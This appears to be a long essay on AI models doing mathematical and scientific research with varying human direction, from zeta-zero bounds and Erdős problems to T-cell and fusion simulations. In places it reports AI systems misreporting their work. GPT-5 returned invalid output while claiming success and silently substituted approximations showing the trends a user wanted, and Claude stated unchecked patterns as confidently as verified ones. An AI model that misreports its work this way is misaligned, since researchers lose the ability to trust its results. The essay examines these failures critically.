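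Errors in code could look like mathematical results. In one of Padhi's programs, a rounding problem filled a table with noise, and the program reported that no solution existed, just as it would have if there really were none. Padhi had the programs report how many candidate solutions they found before comparing any with the data. If they found none, the search was too narrow, while candidates that failed the comparison suggested that Claude had set up the problem incorrectly. Another bug corrupted a sequence only after about its 104th term, so the usual check of the first few terms missed it.

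Claude was also too confident about patterns. In Chomp, it studied positions with three full rows above a tail one square wide, and asked how long the tail must be for the player whose turn it is to lose. As the full rows grow from two squares to six, the answers are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, but at seven squares the answer is 12 rather than 11. Padhi says Claude reported patterns like this with the same confidence as identities it had verified exactly.

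Finally, Claude was bad at judging how much computation a task needed. It wrote one program to compute twelve coefficients when it needed only six, and the program never finished. Padhi found that its running-time estimates were unreliable even when he asked for them, so he timed a small case and extrapolated.

Padhi says he found every error on his list by comparing a result with an independently known quantity. Salim found his by reading the work. The difference probably reflects their training as well as their problems, since Salim had no table of known answers to check his lemma against. Neither method helps much when a model correctly answers a slightly different question than the one it was asked.

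### A written record of corrections

Helmut Hofer, an emeritus professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, spent about two years developing a geometry research project himself before using OpenAI's Codex on it. Codex could recall the relevant theorems, but when the argument became uncertain it sometimes switched to a related problem that was easier and more familiar. *The Mathematician Leads* (Hofer, 2026) describes his remedy, a written record that he calls a research profile.

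Each time Hofer corrects a recurring fault, he and the model turn the correction into an instruction. They note which episode led to it, what effect they expect, what happens when they use it later and when they should remove it. One instruction is not to replace a difficult proposed connection with a familiar problem just because the problem is easier. Another is "An invitation to agree is an invitation to audit." Hofer added it because he wanted the model to check signs, dimensions and logic independently when he asked "Do you agree?"

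A third rule came from a mistake about symmetry. Codex simplified a space by treating all the points on a circle as the same. It applied the rotation to only one part of the space and got an attractive, well-known answer, but the rotation moved two parts at once. The model now has to write down how the symmetry acts on every variable before it makes this kind of simplification.

Hofer proposes testing the profile by comparing four conditions: no profile, a general manual, the mathematician's own profile and someone else's profile. He does not claim that the profile works. If a general manual does just as well as the mathematician's own profile, there is little point in recording one person's habits. The comparison has to use later work, because an instruction written to prevent a particular mistake will seem to help when tested on that mistake.

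The closest evidence he cites comes from programming. Researchers extracted instructions from 206 sessions with 13 developers and tested them on new coding tasks. Instructions pooled from all the developers did best, though their advantage over having no instructions narrowly missed statistical significance. The gains from personal instructions were smaller and also inconclusive. Mathematical research may be different, since the question can change along the way.

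A convincing test would also have to control for Hofer's own expectations. He could, for example, let a colleague choose at random which version the model received in each session, and have someone else count the substantive corrections he made. He would have to repeat the test when he changed models, because some instructions only repair the faults of one model. He also worries that a profile could reinforce his blind spots, so part of it should tell the model to challenge the profile.

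### Checking one model with another

Many researchers now ask a second model to look for mistakes before they read an argument closely. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, gives a promising proof to two or three other models, asks what is wrong with it and then reads it critically himself. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) says their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation because their errors are not independent.

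Suppose three models review the same work, and each overlooks a certain kind of gap one time in ten. If their oversights were independent, all three would miss the gap one time in a thousand. If they always overlooked it together, perhaps because they had learned from similar texts, all three would miss it one time in ten, and the second and third checks would add nothing. The real rate is probably somewhere in between, but a person who sees three approving reviews can't easily tell where.

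In the AdaBoost project, other models quickly found the flaws in Gemini's solutions, and Wang says that asking models to criticise the later proof reduced the number of false claims. He ran the reviews in new conversations and told the models that ambiguity was unacceptable. The models also objected to correct steps, so he repeated the reviews until these objections stopped, to avoid misleading GPT-5.4 Pro when it revised the proof. Even then, GPT and Claude frequently missed gaps and ambiguities that only people found.

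The same difficulty affects computer programs. Wang checked the inequalities in his proof with two computer-algebra systems, which protects against a bug in either one. But both checks followed the same mathematical specification, so a mistake in it would have affected both. Padhi's best checks reached the same answer by different methods. Claude found the three winning Chomp moves in one computation and derived them again in another, and a separately written program confirmed them. Claude wrote all this code, so the checks used different methods but shared an author.

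Lean can do much of this work. Once a proof compiles and passes the usual checks, nobody has to judge whether three reviewers have all missed the same error in step 47. Wang used computer algebra for sixteen groups of finite calculations and proved the rest in ordinary prose, which people had to read. A complete Lean proof might have saved much of that month, especially since the theorem needs only a few short definitions, so its formal statement is relatively easy to check.

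But Lean gives little help with the earlier decisions. It will accept a correct proof of the neighbouring problem that Hofer did not want, and it cannot determine whether ten failed proofs mean that the statement is false. Idrissi also recommends continuing to audit models that have been reliable so far, because an update or a new subject could change how often they fail.

### Whether some people steer better than others

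Hofer suspects that two mathematicians could get very different value from the same model. The most direct evidence that people differ in this way comes from short reasoning problems. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who worked on such problems with and without a model. They used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person at the same time. They estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with a model.

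The two abilities turned out to be distinct. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that the version with two abilities predicted the data about five standard errors better than a version with one.

GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised them by 23. People who solved the problems well on their own still did best overall, but weaker solvers gained the most. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people with a stronger theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or thinks, did better when working with a model but not when working alone. The quality of the model's answers also varied from moment to moment with how much a person took the model's perspective, which a fixed trait such as general intelligence would not easily explain.

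*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* adds that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero got no benefit from the model. The estimated effect is −0.07, but the uncertainty runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so a real benefit is still possible. These problems are also very different from two weeks of work on AdaBoost, where the person has to judge which unfinished argument is worth another day.

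*ChatBench*, which collected 7,336 conversations about 396 test questions, found that a model's accuracy when working alone did not predict its accuracy when working with a user. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an analysis of 106 experiments comparing people working with AI to each working alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the person, human involvement often made the result worse.

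*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a more recent analysis of such experiments, found that AI helped people most when it was the stronger of the two. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a person can do much better with a model than alone and still do worse than the model would by itself. Combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, as Wang and his two models did.

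Experiments with researchers have not yet established who steers models well. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had 35 student teams write 70 one-page research proposals, some with AI and some without. Human reviewers saw no significant difference in quality between the two groups, and revision improved the proposals in both. The comparison is rough because only one of the 20 research questions appeared in both groups, and the study did not measure individual skill with models. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) covered more than 31,000 manuscripts, but it gave every author in the AI group feedback produced by the same fixed procedure, to exclude differences in prompting skill.

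To measure how well people steer a model, someone would have to give a group of researchers the same model and the same series of unsolved problems, with enough problems per person to separate skill from luck. The group should include a few people with as little formal training as Padhi, because his results make it hard to assume that the best mathematicians would steer best.

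## Results obtained with almost no human direction

Padhi supplied no mathematics, but he spent a summer looking for Claude's errors and deciding when to give up on an approach. Other people did much less in 2026 and still got results that impressed specialists. Some sent a single prompt, and one sent mostly encouragement. These cases are the best evidence against the idea that a model needs an expert to direct it, although records show that several involved more human input than the headlines suggested.

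### Two thirds of the zeta zeros

The nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these zeros lie on one vertical line, called the critical line. Mathematicians have proved that at least a certain fraction of them do. Norman Levinson showed that this fraction is at least one third in 1974, Brian Conrey raised it to two fifths in 1989, and a group of four raised it to 5/12, or about 41.7%, in 2020.

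In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. It did not prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it raised the proven share from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another of the company's mathematicians, checked the argument, and Conrey and another outside expert examined the paper. Claude also worked with another employee on a Lean proof.

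The main idea of *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (Claude, 2026) is to take the N zeros in a long stretch and build a matrix, a square table of numbers, that can be calculated from either the zeros or the primes. Each zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue of the matrix. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair also accounts for at most one, although it contains two zeros. With s different zeros on the line and p pairs off it, there are at most s + p positive eigenvalues, while s + 2p is at most N.

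The primes determine the sizes. Suitably scaled, the eigenvalues add up to about N and their squares to about 4N/3. If n of them are positive, those n add up to at least N, so their squares add up to at least N²/n. This can't exceed 4N/3, so n is at least 3N/4. Therefore

s + p ≥ ¾N and s + 2p ≤ N.

Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives s ≥ ½N, so at least half the zeros are on the line. Claude's first version stopped there. The final version uses a sharper inequality about the whole matrix, which gives s ≥ 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = ⅔N, and a better choice of test functions adds half a percentage point. The argument does not establish whether the remaining third of the zeros are on the line. The result held the record for about three months, until the proof of the full hypothesis in November.

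Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) records how a subagent labelled E2 reached a result that nobody had asked for. The main Claude session had told E2 to put an upper limit on the number of zeros off the line by counting negative eigenvalues. After fifty minutes E2 concluded that this was hopeless, because the count was zero in every range it could compute. An hour and a half later it tried counting positive eigenvalues instead. The main session responded "my prior is that it's wrong" and sent the argument to three more subagents, each of which looked for a different kind of flaw without seeing the others' work.

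Claude also devised most of its own safeguards. Its subagents had to test each idea on functions that resemble the zeta function but for which the hypothesis is false, since an argument that would also prove the hypothesis for those functions must be wrong. Padhi had to keep asking for this sort of test, though he was using a different Claude model.

Anthropic describes Sumner's messages as mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself", but two of them did more. About twenty minutes before E2 started, he told Claude to go ahead with one of its options and then to "come up with more ideas and directions". Claude listed seven, and E2 was the second. Later, when Claude had a bound of one half, he asked whether it could push the number further, and a new subagent found the inequality that gives two thirds. Neither message contains any mathematics, so they aren't guidance in the strict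 sense, and any attentive manager could have written them. But without them the run might have produced nothing, or stopped at one half. Claude's paper calls Sumner "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author", which seems to overstate his role.

### Whether encouragement helped

According to Anthropic, the encouragement seems to have helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism. The start of the second session somewhat supports this. Sumner asked for "a big leap of faith", and Claude declined, saying that confidence doesn't affect whether a proof survives review. When he pressed it again, it launched 23 subagents to try different approaches.

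A single run can't show that the encouragement caused this, and Claude's paper describes its own advice on prompting as "a sample of one". Any message would have given Claude another turn, and a plain "continue" might have worked equally well. In the second session, Claude could learn from the failures of the first, and it went much deeper. E2's task came from something another subagent had found that night. Luck may have mattered too, since most of the other approaches failed. Similar attempts may also have failed and gone unpublished.

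A fair test would compare encouraging messages with neutral ones and record how long each run lasts. According to Scientific American, the prompt for another proof instructed the model to use up to 64 agents and to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. An instruction like that could help simply by making the model do more work.

### Gowers and the sumsets

Gowers reports that he contributed no mathematics to his experiment with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in May 2026. He began with a question by Mel Nathanson about sumsets. The sumset of a set of k whole numbers consists of all the sums of two members of the set, including a member added to itself. It has at least 2k − 1 members and at most k(k + 1)/2. Nathanson had shown how to get every size in between using numbers below 2ᵏ, and he asked whether smaller numbers would do.

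ChatGPT answered in 17 minutes and 5 seconds with a construction whose numbers grow only like k². For a set of 30 numbers, this brings their size down from about a billion to something like a thousand. Nathanson's construction in effect combined evenly spaced numbers, which have few different sums, with powers of 2, which have as many different sums as possible. ChatGPT replaced the powers of 2 with a more compact set with the same property. Such sets are well known, and Gowers thinks the replacement becomes obvious once one describes Nathanson's argument this way.

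He then asked about sums of h numbers instead of two. Work by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had given a bound exponential in k for each fixed h. The exchange went as follows.

| Request | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Improve Rajagopal's bound | 16 min 41 s | Exponential in kᵅ, for any α above ½ |
| Write this up | 47 min 39 s | First preprint |
| Try for a polynomial bound | 13 min 33 s | A plan with some unchecked technical statements |
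| Check those statements | 9 min 12 s | All confirmed |
| Write this up | 31 min 40 s | Second preprint |

The work took the model just under two hours, two thirds of which it spent writing. Rajagopal considers the first improvement a routine modification of his work, but he would have been very proud to find the second after a week or two of thought.

Rajagopal's construction used geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, which grow exponentially. These series were useful because their sums coincide in a few predictable ways, such as 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0. ChatGPT started instead with fairly small numbers u₁, u₂, … that have no such coincidences among themselves, and then added 4u₁, 4u₂, … to the set. Each u produces one coincidence of the right kind, u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0, without requiring exponential growth. Rajagopal calculated that for large k the numbers need not exceed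 about k to the power 10h³. They must be at least about kʰ, which leaves a large gap between the two bounds.

Gowers's understanding of the problem can't have steered the model, because he had misjudged why it was hard. He thought the obstacle was that nobody knew which sumset sizes occur. Rajagopal later explained that his own paper settles this question for large k, and that the hard part is building the sets.

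The model still had some human guidance. In his section of the same post, Rajagopal writes that he asked ChatGPT "(through Tim)" whether there are sets that behave like his geometric series but contain only numbers of polynomial size. He had no idea whether this was possible, but the question was still valuable guidance because it picked out the one component of a long proof that had to change. In Gowers's slightly different account, Rajagopal and ChatGPT had both speculated about what a polynomial bound would need, and Gowers then asked the model to try.

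The two accounts are consistent if Gowers passed on Rajagopal's question. "Zero" would then describe only Gowers's own contribution, not the total human contribution. The post does not quote the request, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT had already identified the same obstacle.

Gowers also chose a good source of problems. He picked Nathanson's paper because it asks many questions about fairly new quantities. Someone writing such a paper rarely has time to spend a week or two on each question, so some are probably not very hard.

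### An amateur's single prompt

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem from Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. He had no particular reason for choosing it and did not know its history. According to Physics World, he supplied only the problem statement.

The question concerns primitive sets, such as the primes, in which no number divides another. Erdős scored each such set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every a in the set, and he conjectured that the highest possible score falls to exactly 1 as the numbers in the set get larger. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had proved a related conjecture in his doctoral thesis but got stuck on this one. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao explains that everyone who looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move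 one". GPT-5.4 Pro instead used a formula that was well known in neighbouring subjects.

This is about as close as anyone has come to a result without human direction, but people still had to recognise its significance and make the proof readable. Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, who realised that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman says the raw proof was "quite poor" and that it took an expert to understand the model's argument. He and Tao have since shortened the proof.

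People can mistake a known result for a new one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found existing solutions in papers that Bloom didn't know about. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. A correct new result could also go unrecognised. Tao says that problem sites such as Bloom's now hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check. Some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to check them.

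Price's success is also weak evidence of how often a single prompt works. He and Barreto had been giving Erdős problems to ChatGPT since late 2025, at first choosing them at random, and no one has published a count of the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides something closer to a success rate. Bloom selected 68 of the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models then worked on them without human help, with a budget of $300 per problem, and had to give their answers in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Price's odds were probably better, because these problems are harder than the average Erdős problem and had already remained unsolved after months of attempts by people like him.

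### Conitzer's open problem

In 2015, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, publicly posed a problem about designing optimal mechanisms (rules for making group decisions when participants may misreport what they want). He also suggested it to various people over the years. When he tried it with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model made only partial progress. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell then gave the problem to the same model, which solved it on the first attempt after nearly an hour.

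According to Conitzer in *Even more on AI and math*, O'Donnell added one suggestion, to try proving NP-hardness first. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. NP-hardness was one of the two likely answers, so O'Donnell was choosing which answer to pursue first, much like Wang's instruction to look for a counterexample to AdaBoost cycling. O'Donnell, who does not work in Conitzer's area, made the suggestion because he thought the model was probably better at hardness proofs, so it drew more on his knowledge of the model than of the problem.

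As with Lupsasca's warm-up question, one failure without the hint and one success with it can't show that the hint mattered. The same model did not solve a second problem that Conitzer posted with the first.

Conitzer found the model's proof, at more than seven pages, so hard to follow that he decided to prove the theorem himself. His proof took two pages and gave a slightly stronger result. He says it helped to know from the model's proof which way the answer would go.

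### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026 Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, and their only other input was occasional comments on priorities or encouragement. A team of Claude agents stated and proved 29,511 intermediate theorems and checked one another's work.

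The agents managed the project themselves, and their plans were often too pessimistic. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated that the rest of one major component, a theorem of Barry Mazur's, would take one to three weeks. They finished the part they needed that evening. Before working on a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. But about an hour and a half before the end, an objection from another agent prompted one agent to recheck a lemma it had approved. It found that the lemma was false and that it had missed this by cancelling a term on the wrong side of an equation.

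That is very little supervision for a task of this size, but the mathematics already existed. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the proof in the 1990s, Claude followed a later exposition of it, and 106 of Claude's files are adapted from earlier Lean projects, one of them led from Imperial College London. Claude therefore started with a route already known to reach the theorem, which someone working on an open problem doesn't have. The run is strong evidence that models can carry out an enormous plan without help, but only weak evidence that they can devise one themselves.

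People may also have occasionally commented on the mathematics. On the sixth day, Claude considered a human reviewer's remark that the proof follows Mazur's 1977 argument rather than the 1978 one usually cited. The agents had already finished that part, so the remark changed nothing. The published excerpts, most of which Claude chose, don't show how many other comments there were.

### First Proof's controlled tests

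All of these are successes that someone chose to announce. First Proof, by contrast, sets the problems and rules beforehand and publishes failures too. Its first batch, in February 2026, was informal. AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems, but Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* explains that it was sometimes hard to tell the systems' work from that of the mathematicians coaxing them. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems, people selected the best of a few attempts for the company to present.

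For the second batch, in May and June, the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research and for which the contributors had unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried their problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the final ten. Each of the four systems tested then received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer, with no further contact. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a fixed prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times following a procedure their designers wrote in advance.

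Thirty expert referees graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced each one. Two or three referees read each solution, and the editors then rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as passes. A gap was minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and would not need to see the correction.

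Together the systems passed on seven problems. A full run cost between $117, for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and $4,799, for a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a harness built mainly by researchers in Zurich and Aarhus, on a team that included Liam Price. This harness passed on six problems for about $3,200. Its developers compared it with a single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on nine of the problems, and the single query passed on four, at about $12 per problem.

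The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. One problem, about a randomly disturbed equation, had taken its contributors four or five weeks and required people with different expertise. One system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Larry Guth's geometry problem had taken him about two weeks, at a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it.

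It seems that a brief hint from a person could have prevented some failures. On a question in computability theory, Princeton's harness tried to prove that the answer was no, when the correct answer is yes. The other three systems passed. Princeton's harness also had technical faults during the run, which may have contributed to its failure.

"No human input" describes only the run itself. Richard Schwartz contributed a variation on a problem about paper Möbius bands that he had spent about four years solving, on and off. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his solution could handle the variation fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. One followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same diagram labels, without citing it. The contributors had also established beforehand that each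 problem was worth asking and had a reasonably short proof, and four of the ten stated outright what to prove.

A third batch, in October, tested five systems on ten problems with proofs of up to twelve pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got nine right for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra, queried once per problem, got seven right for $36 in total. At least one system solved each problem. A harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none and cost about $2,000. Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two batches into one success rate because the problems and the scoring had changed.

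The new scoring gave negative marks for wrong answers, to discourage systems from wasting the referees' time. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege, Anthropic's entry, submitted nothing for five of the ten problems. It got three of the other five right.

On the problems compared in each batch, ProofCouncil solved two more than a single query to OpenAI's model did. With so few problems, either difference could be luck, but together they suggest that a good procedure helps. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among ProofCouncil's models, along with a stronger version of it and models from Anthropic and Google. Better models may therefore explain part of the gap, and so may spending fifty times as much. ProofCouncil's designers supplied their direction once, in code, before they had seen any of the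 problems. Programs can increasingly do work that people do by hand, such as checking references and demanding a second proof.

On the third batch, a mathematician's guidance could have added at most one problem to ProofCouncil's score. Harder problems would leave more room for improvement, so they would be a better test of the effect of guidance.

### When a person makes the result worse

Guidance can also lower a score. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments and found that human involvement often had this effect when the AI was better at the task than the human.

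Human review can improve a weaker model's results but worsen a stronger one's. Suppose a person reviews a model's answers to 100 questions, corrects half of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrules one in ten of the right ones. If the model alone gets 60 right, the person corrects 20 answers and wrongly changes 6, so the pair gets 74. If a better model gets 90 right, the same person corrects 5 and wrongly changes 9, so the pair gets 86, which is fewer than the model gets alone. The person is equally careful both times, but the better model's answers include fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to overrule. Advice based on experiments with older models may therefore be wrong for newer ones.

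A proof is harder to spoil in this way, because a mathematician who doubts a step can check it, and Lean will accept a correct formal proof regardless of anyone's opinion. The greater danger in mathematics is probably steering the model away from a good approach before it has a proof. Tao says everyone who had worked on the primitive-set problem started with the same standard moves. If Price had known the literature, he might well have included those moves in his prompt, and GPT-5.4 Pro might have followed them into the same dead end.

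Gowers nearly made a similar mistake. He doubted that ChatGPT would manage anything interesting for sums of h numbers, because he didn't see how to get around one difficulty. If he had explained that difficulty to the model to help it, the model could have worked on an obstacle that Rajagopal had already removed.

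## Sciences where no proof can check the answer

A mathematician can check ChatGPT's sumset construction by reading the proof, but a biologist who doubts a model's explanation of how some cells behave has to grow more cells. That may take weeks, and the result may fit two explanations equally well. A wrong answer that sounds right can therefore go unnoticed for months, especially if it agrees with what the researchers expected.

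Smidt (2026) points out in *Physics Is Different* that standards of evidence vary even within physics. Anyone can test Scherrer's integral numerically or substitute Lupsasca's symmetries into his equation, but neither check could show that cosmic strings exist. A simulation is quick to repeat, but it shows only what follows from the physics put into it. The scientist therefore has to supply measurements and judge whether a calculation leaves out something that matters in the real world.

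### An old puzzle about T cells

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, had a result from several years earlier that he could not fully explain. His group had activated helper T cells, a type of immune cell, in the presence of 2-deoxy-D-glucose (2-DG), a molecule that resembles glucose and stops cells from using it. After two days they washed the 2-DG out and let the cells multiply for two weeks. The treated cells then included many more Th17 cells, which promote inflammation, so the two-day exposure had a lasting effect.

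Unutmaz gave GPT-5 Pro an unpublished figure showing the measurements, along with a long prompt that Bubeck and colleagues reproduce. He described the experiment and asked for an analysis of the data, all potential mechanisms, and further experiments to tell them apart. He also asked what would change if he started with only naive cells, which have never encountered their target, or only memory cells, which have. His questions contained a good deal of immunology, and his wording suggested one explanation, because he called the treatment "transient glycolysis inhibition", glycolysis being the process by which cells break down glucose for energy.

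GPT-5 Pro answered after 17 minutes. It noted that cells grown with little glucose showed a weaker effect, so a shortage of energy was probably not the whole cause. But 2-DG also disrupts N-linked glycosylation, in which a cell attaches chains of sugars to its proteins. The model suggested that without these chains, fewer working receptors for a growth signal called IL-2 would reach the cell's surface. IL-2 normally limits the development of Th17 cells, so a weaker signal would let more of them develop. The model also listed three other possible mechanisms, including that 2-DG mostly harmed the other kinds of T cell.

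To separate the two effects of 2-DG, the model proposed adding mannose, a sugar that restores glycosylation but not glycolysis. If the extra Th17 cells disappeared, disrupted glycosylation would be the cause. The laboratory had already done this experiment, and mannose had removed most or all of the increase in Th17 cells.

Unutmaz acknowledges that GPT-5 Pro may have known this result, because his group had described a mannose experiment in a preprint. The group had also tried mannose only weeks after the original experiment, presumably because somebody already suspected glycosylation, so the mannose result supports an idea the laboratory probably already had. The model's own addition was the link through IL-2, which had not occurred to the group. GPT-5 Pro suggested how to test this link, for example by adding extra IL-2 to see whether it cancels the effect, but the group had not tested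 it when Unutmaz wrote his account.

A later prediction relied less on published research. Unutmaz uploaded another unpublished figure, which showed that 2-DG sharply reduced PD-1 and LAG-3, two receptors that act as brakes on killer T cells. Among naive cells, the share with both receptors fell from about 94% to 0.8%. He then asked how the same treatment would affect memory killer cells engineered to attack lymphoma. GPT-5 Pro predicted that they would kill about as many cancer cells as usual, or slightly fewer, in the first 24 hours, but more over 72 hours. Unutmaz had already run this experiment but not published it, and he says the model was nearly perfect in predicting that killing would improve.

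The model is very unlikely to have copied this answer. But it had only three broad outcomes to choose from (better, worse or no change), and Unutmaz had just told it that the cells' brakes were weaker, which made "better" the natural guess. Readers cannot check the 24-hour and 72-hour forecasts because the measurements are unpublished. Twenty such predictions, including some for experiments whose results surprised the laboratory, would be much better evidence.

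Unutmaz also credits the model with predicting that memory cells, not naive ones, are responsible for the extra Th17 cells. Its first reply leaned that way, but the firm statement he quotes refers to his own experiment on sorted cells, so the model already had the result by then. He believes GPT-5 Pro contributed enough to deserve co-authorship. He reports no corrections to its reasoning, so his contribution was almost entirely the data, the questions and the experiments he had already done.

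### Six hours on fusion fuel

Brian Spears, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had to correct GPT-5 much more often. He works on inertial confinement fusion, which compresses a capsule of deuterium and tritium until a hot spot ignites at its centre. The burning then has to spread into the colder, denser fuel around it. Spears wanted to know how the density should rise from the hot spot to this fuel. He expected the burning to start and then die out if the rise was very gradual, and to be hard to start if it was very steep. He explained this in his first prompt and asked for the best profile in between.

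He also chose the simplifications. The fuel would not move, the capsule would have three regions, and the model would include heat conduction, heating by alpha particles (the helium nuclei that fusion releases) and energy lost as radiation. GPT-5 turned this into an equation for the temperature T of fuel with density ρ and heat capacity C:

ρC ∂T/∂t = conduction + alpha heating − radiation loss.

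The model wrote the code in a few minutes and supplied the physical data before Spears asked for them. He thinks the code would have taken him a few working days.

Finding an interesting case took longer, because everything exploded if the hot spot was too strong and nothing spread if it was too weak. Spears spent several hours adjusting the conditions, while GPT-5 returned noise or invalid numbers and reported success. When he pointed out a specific fault, GPT-5 usually suggested a good fix, such as a finer grid to follow the edge of the burning region. He warns that it "silently swaps out detailed numerical solves for approximations" that show the trends the user wants.

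In the simulations, the density at a distance d from the hot spot was

ρ(d) = ρ₀ + sd + cd²,

rescaled so that the 45-micrometre ramp always ended at the density of the cold fuel. The burning spread fastest, at up to about 100 kilometres per second, around s = 3.0 × 10⁹ and c = −4.5 × 10¹³ in standard units. Spears then asked GPT-5 for a theory of why these values were best, partly to check that it had not invented the physics. It answered that a negative c makes the density rise gently at first and steeply later. This would leave a region of thin fuel next to the hot spot, where alpha particles and conduction could heat the fuel before the burning arrived. A formula based on this picture came close to the simulated optimum, which gave Spears confidence in both.

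But a negative c makes the curve steep at first and flatter later, which is the opposite of the gentle initial rise described in the explanation. With the best values, the density completes 64% of its rise in the first quarter of the ramp and reaches that of the cold fuel by halfway. Anyone who followed the explanation when designing a capsule would be using a profile that the simulation results did not support.

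Spears prints what he describes as the complete code behind the results, and it raises more doubts. The code includes a formula for how far alpha particles travel but never uses it, and it deposits their energy exactly where they form. Its radiation constant is so small that a cubic metre of dense fuel at the ignition temperature would radiate less than 10⁻²⁴ watts. Yet the explanation depends on both alpha-particle travel and radiation loss. If this is the code he ran, the match between theory and simulation is no evidence that the theory is right. It may even be an example of the silent substitution he warned about.

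Spears is an expert, and he had caught many of GPT-5's errors that day. This explanation was harder to doubt because it agreed with his simulation and his expectations. It also came from the same model that had written the simulation, with the result already available to it. A second simulation by someone who had not seen the explanation would have been a better check. Spears meant the simulation to develop his intuition before fuller simulations and experiments, so the mistakes may have done little harm. But nothing in the procedure would have revealed them.

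### Physics in 2026

*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) opens with a test by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru. In spring 2026, he gave a leading model a problem that he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong, though it did better than he expected. Raju could tell it was wrong because he already had the answer. A physicist who asked the same question as part of new research would have had to find the mistake without a known answer to check against.

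Raju and a colleague then collected 50 unpublished results from other physicists, each of which would take a top specialist about a day to derive. In September, leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. By the time the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90%, with one prompt per problem and at an average cost of less than $3 per correct answer. When the physicists showed it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong, it attributed the errors to the human solutions. It was right in every case but one, which brought its score to 49 out of 50. The remaining problem was something of a trick question.

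So the specialists had written the wrong answers, and the errors had gone unnoticed even though the answers were prepared for a test. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin wrote one of them. He now gives Astra one of his old papers every day, and Astra comments on nearly all of them. Karch has a free subscription from OpenAI, but that doesn't change the fact that the test answers contained errors.

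These problems all had definite answers. Raju told Kagan-Kans that they had reached the ceiling of "well-defined calculations that people can do", and that he would not make a second version. Models can also carry out established but difficult procedures in new research. The physics blog 4gravitons describes a significant next step in an existing research programme, done with Claude Science for about $1,000 and with little guidance. People had chosen the programme and developed the procedure, and the author was not surprised by the result because good models could by then follow such procedures consistently.

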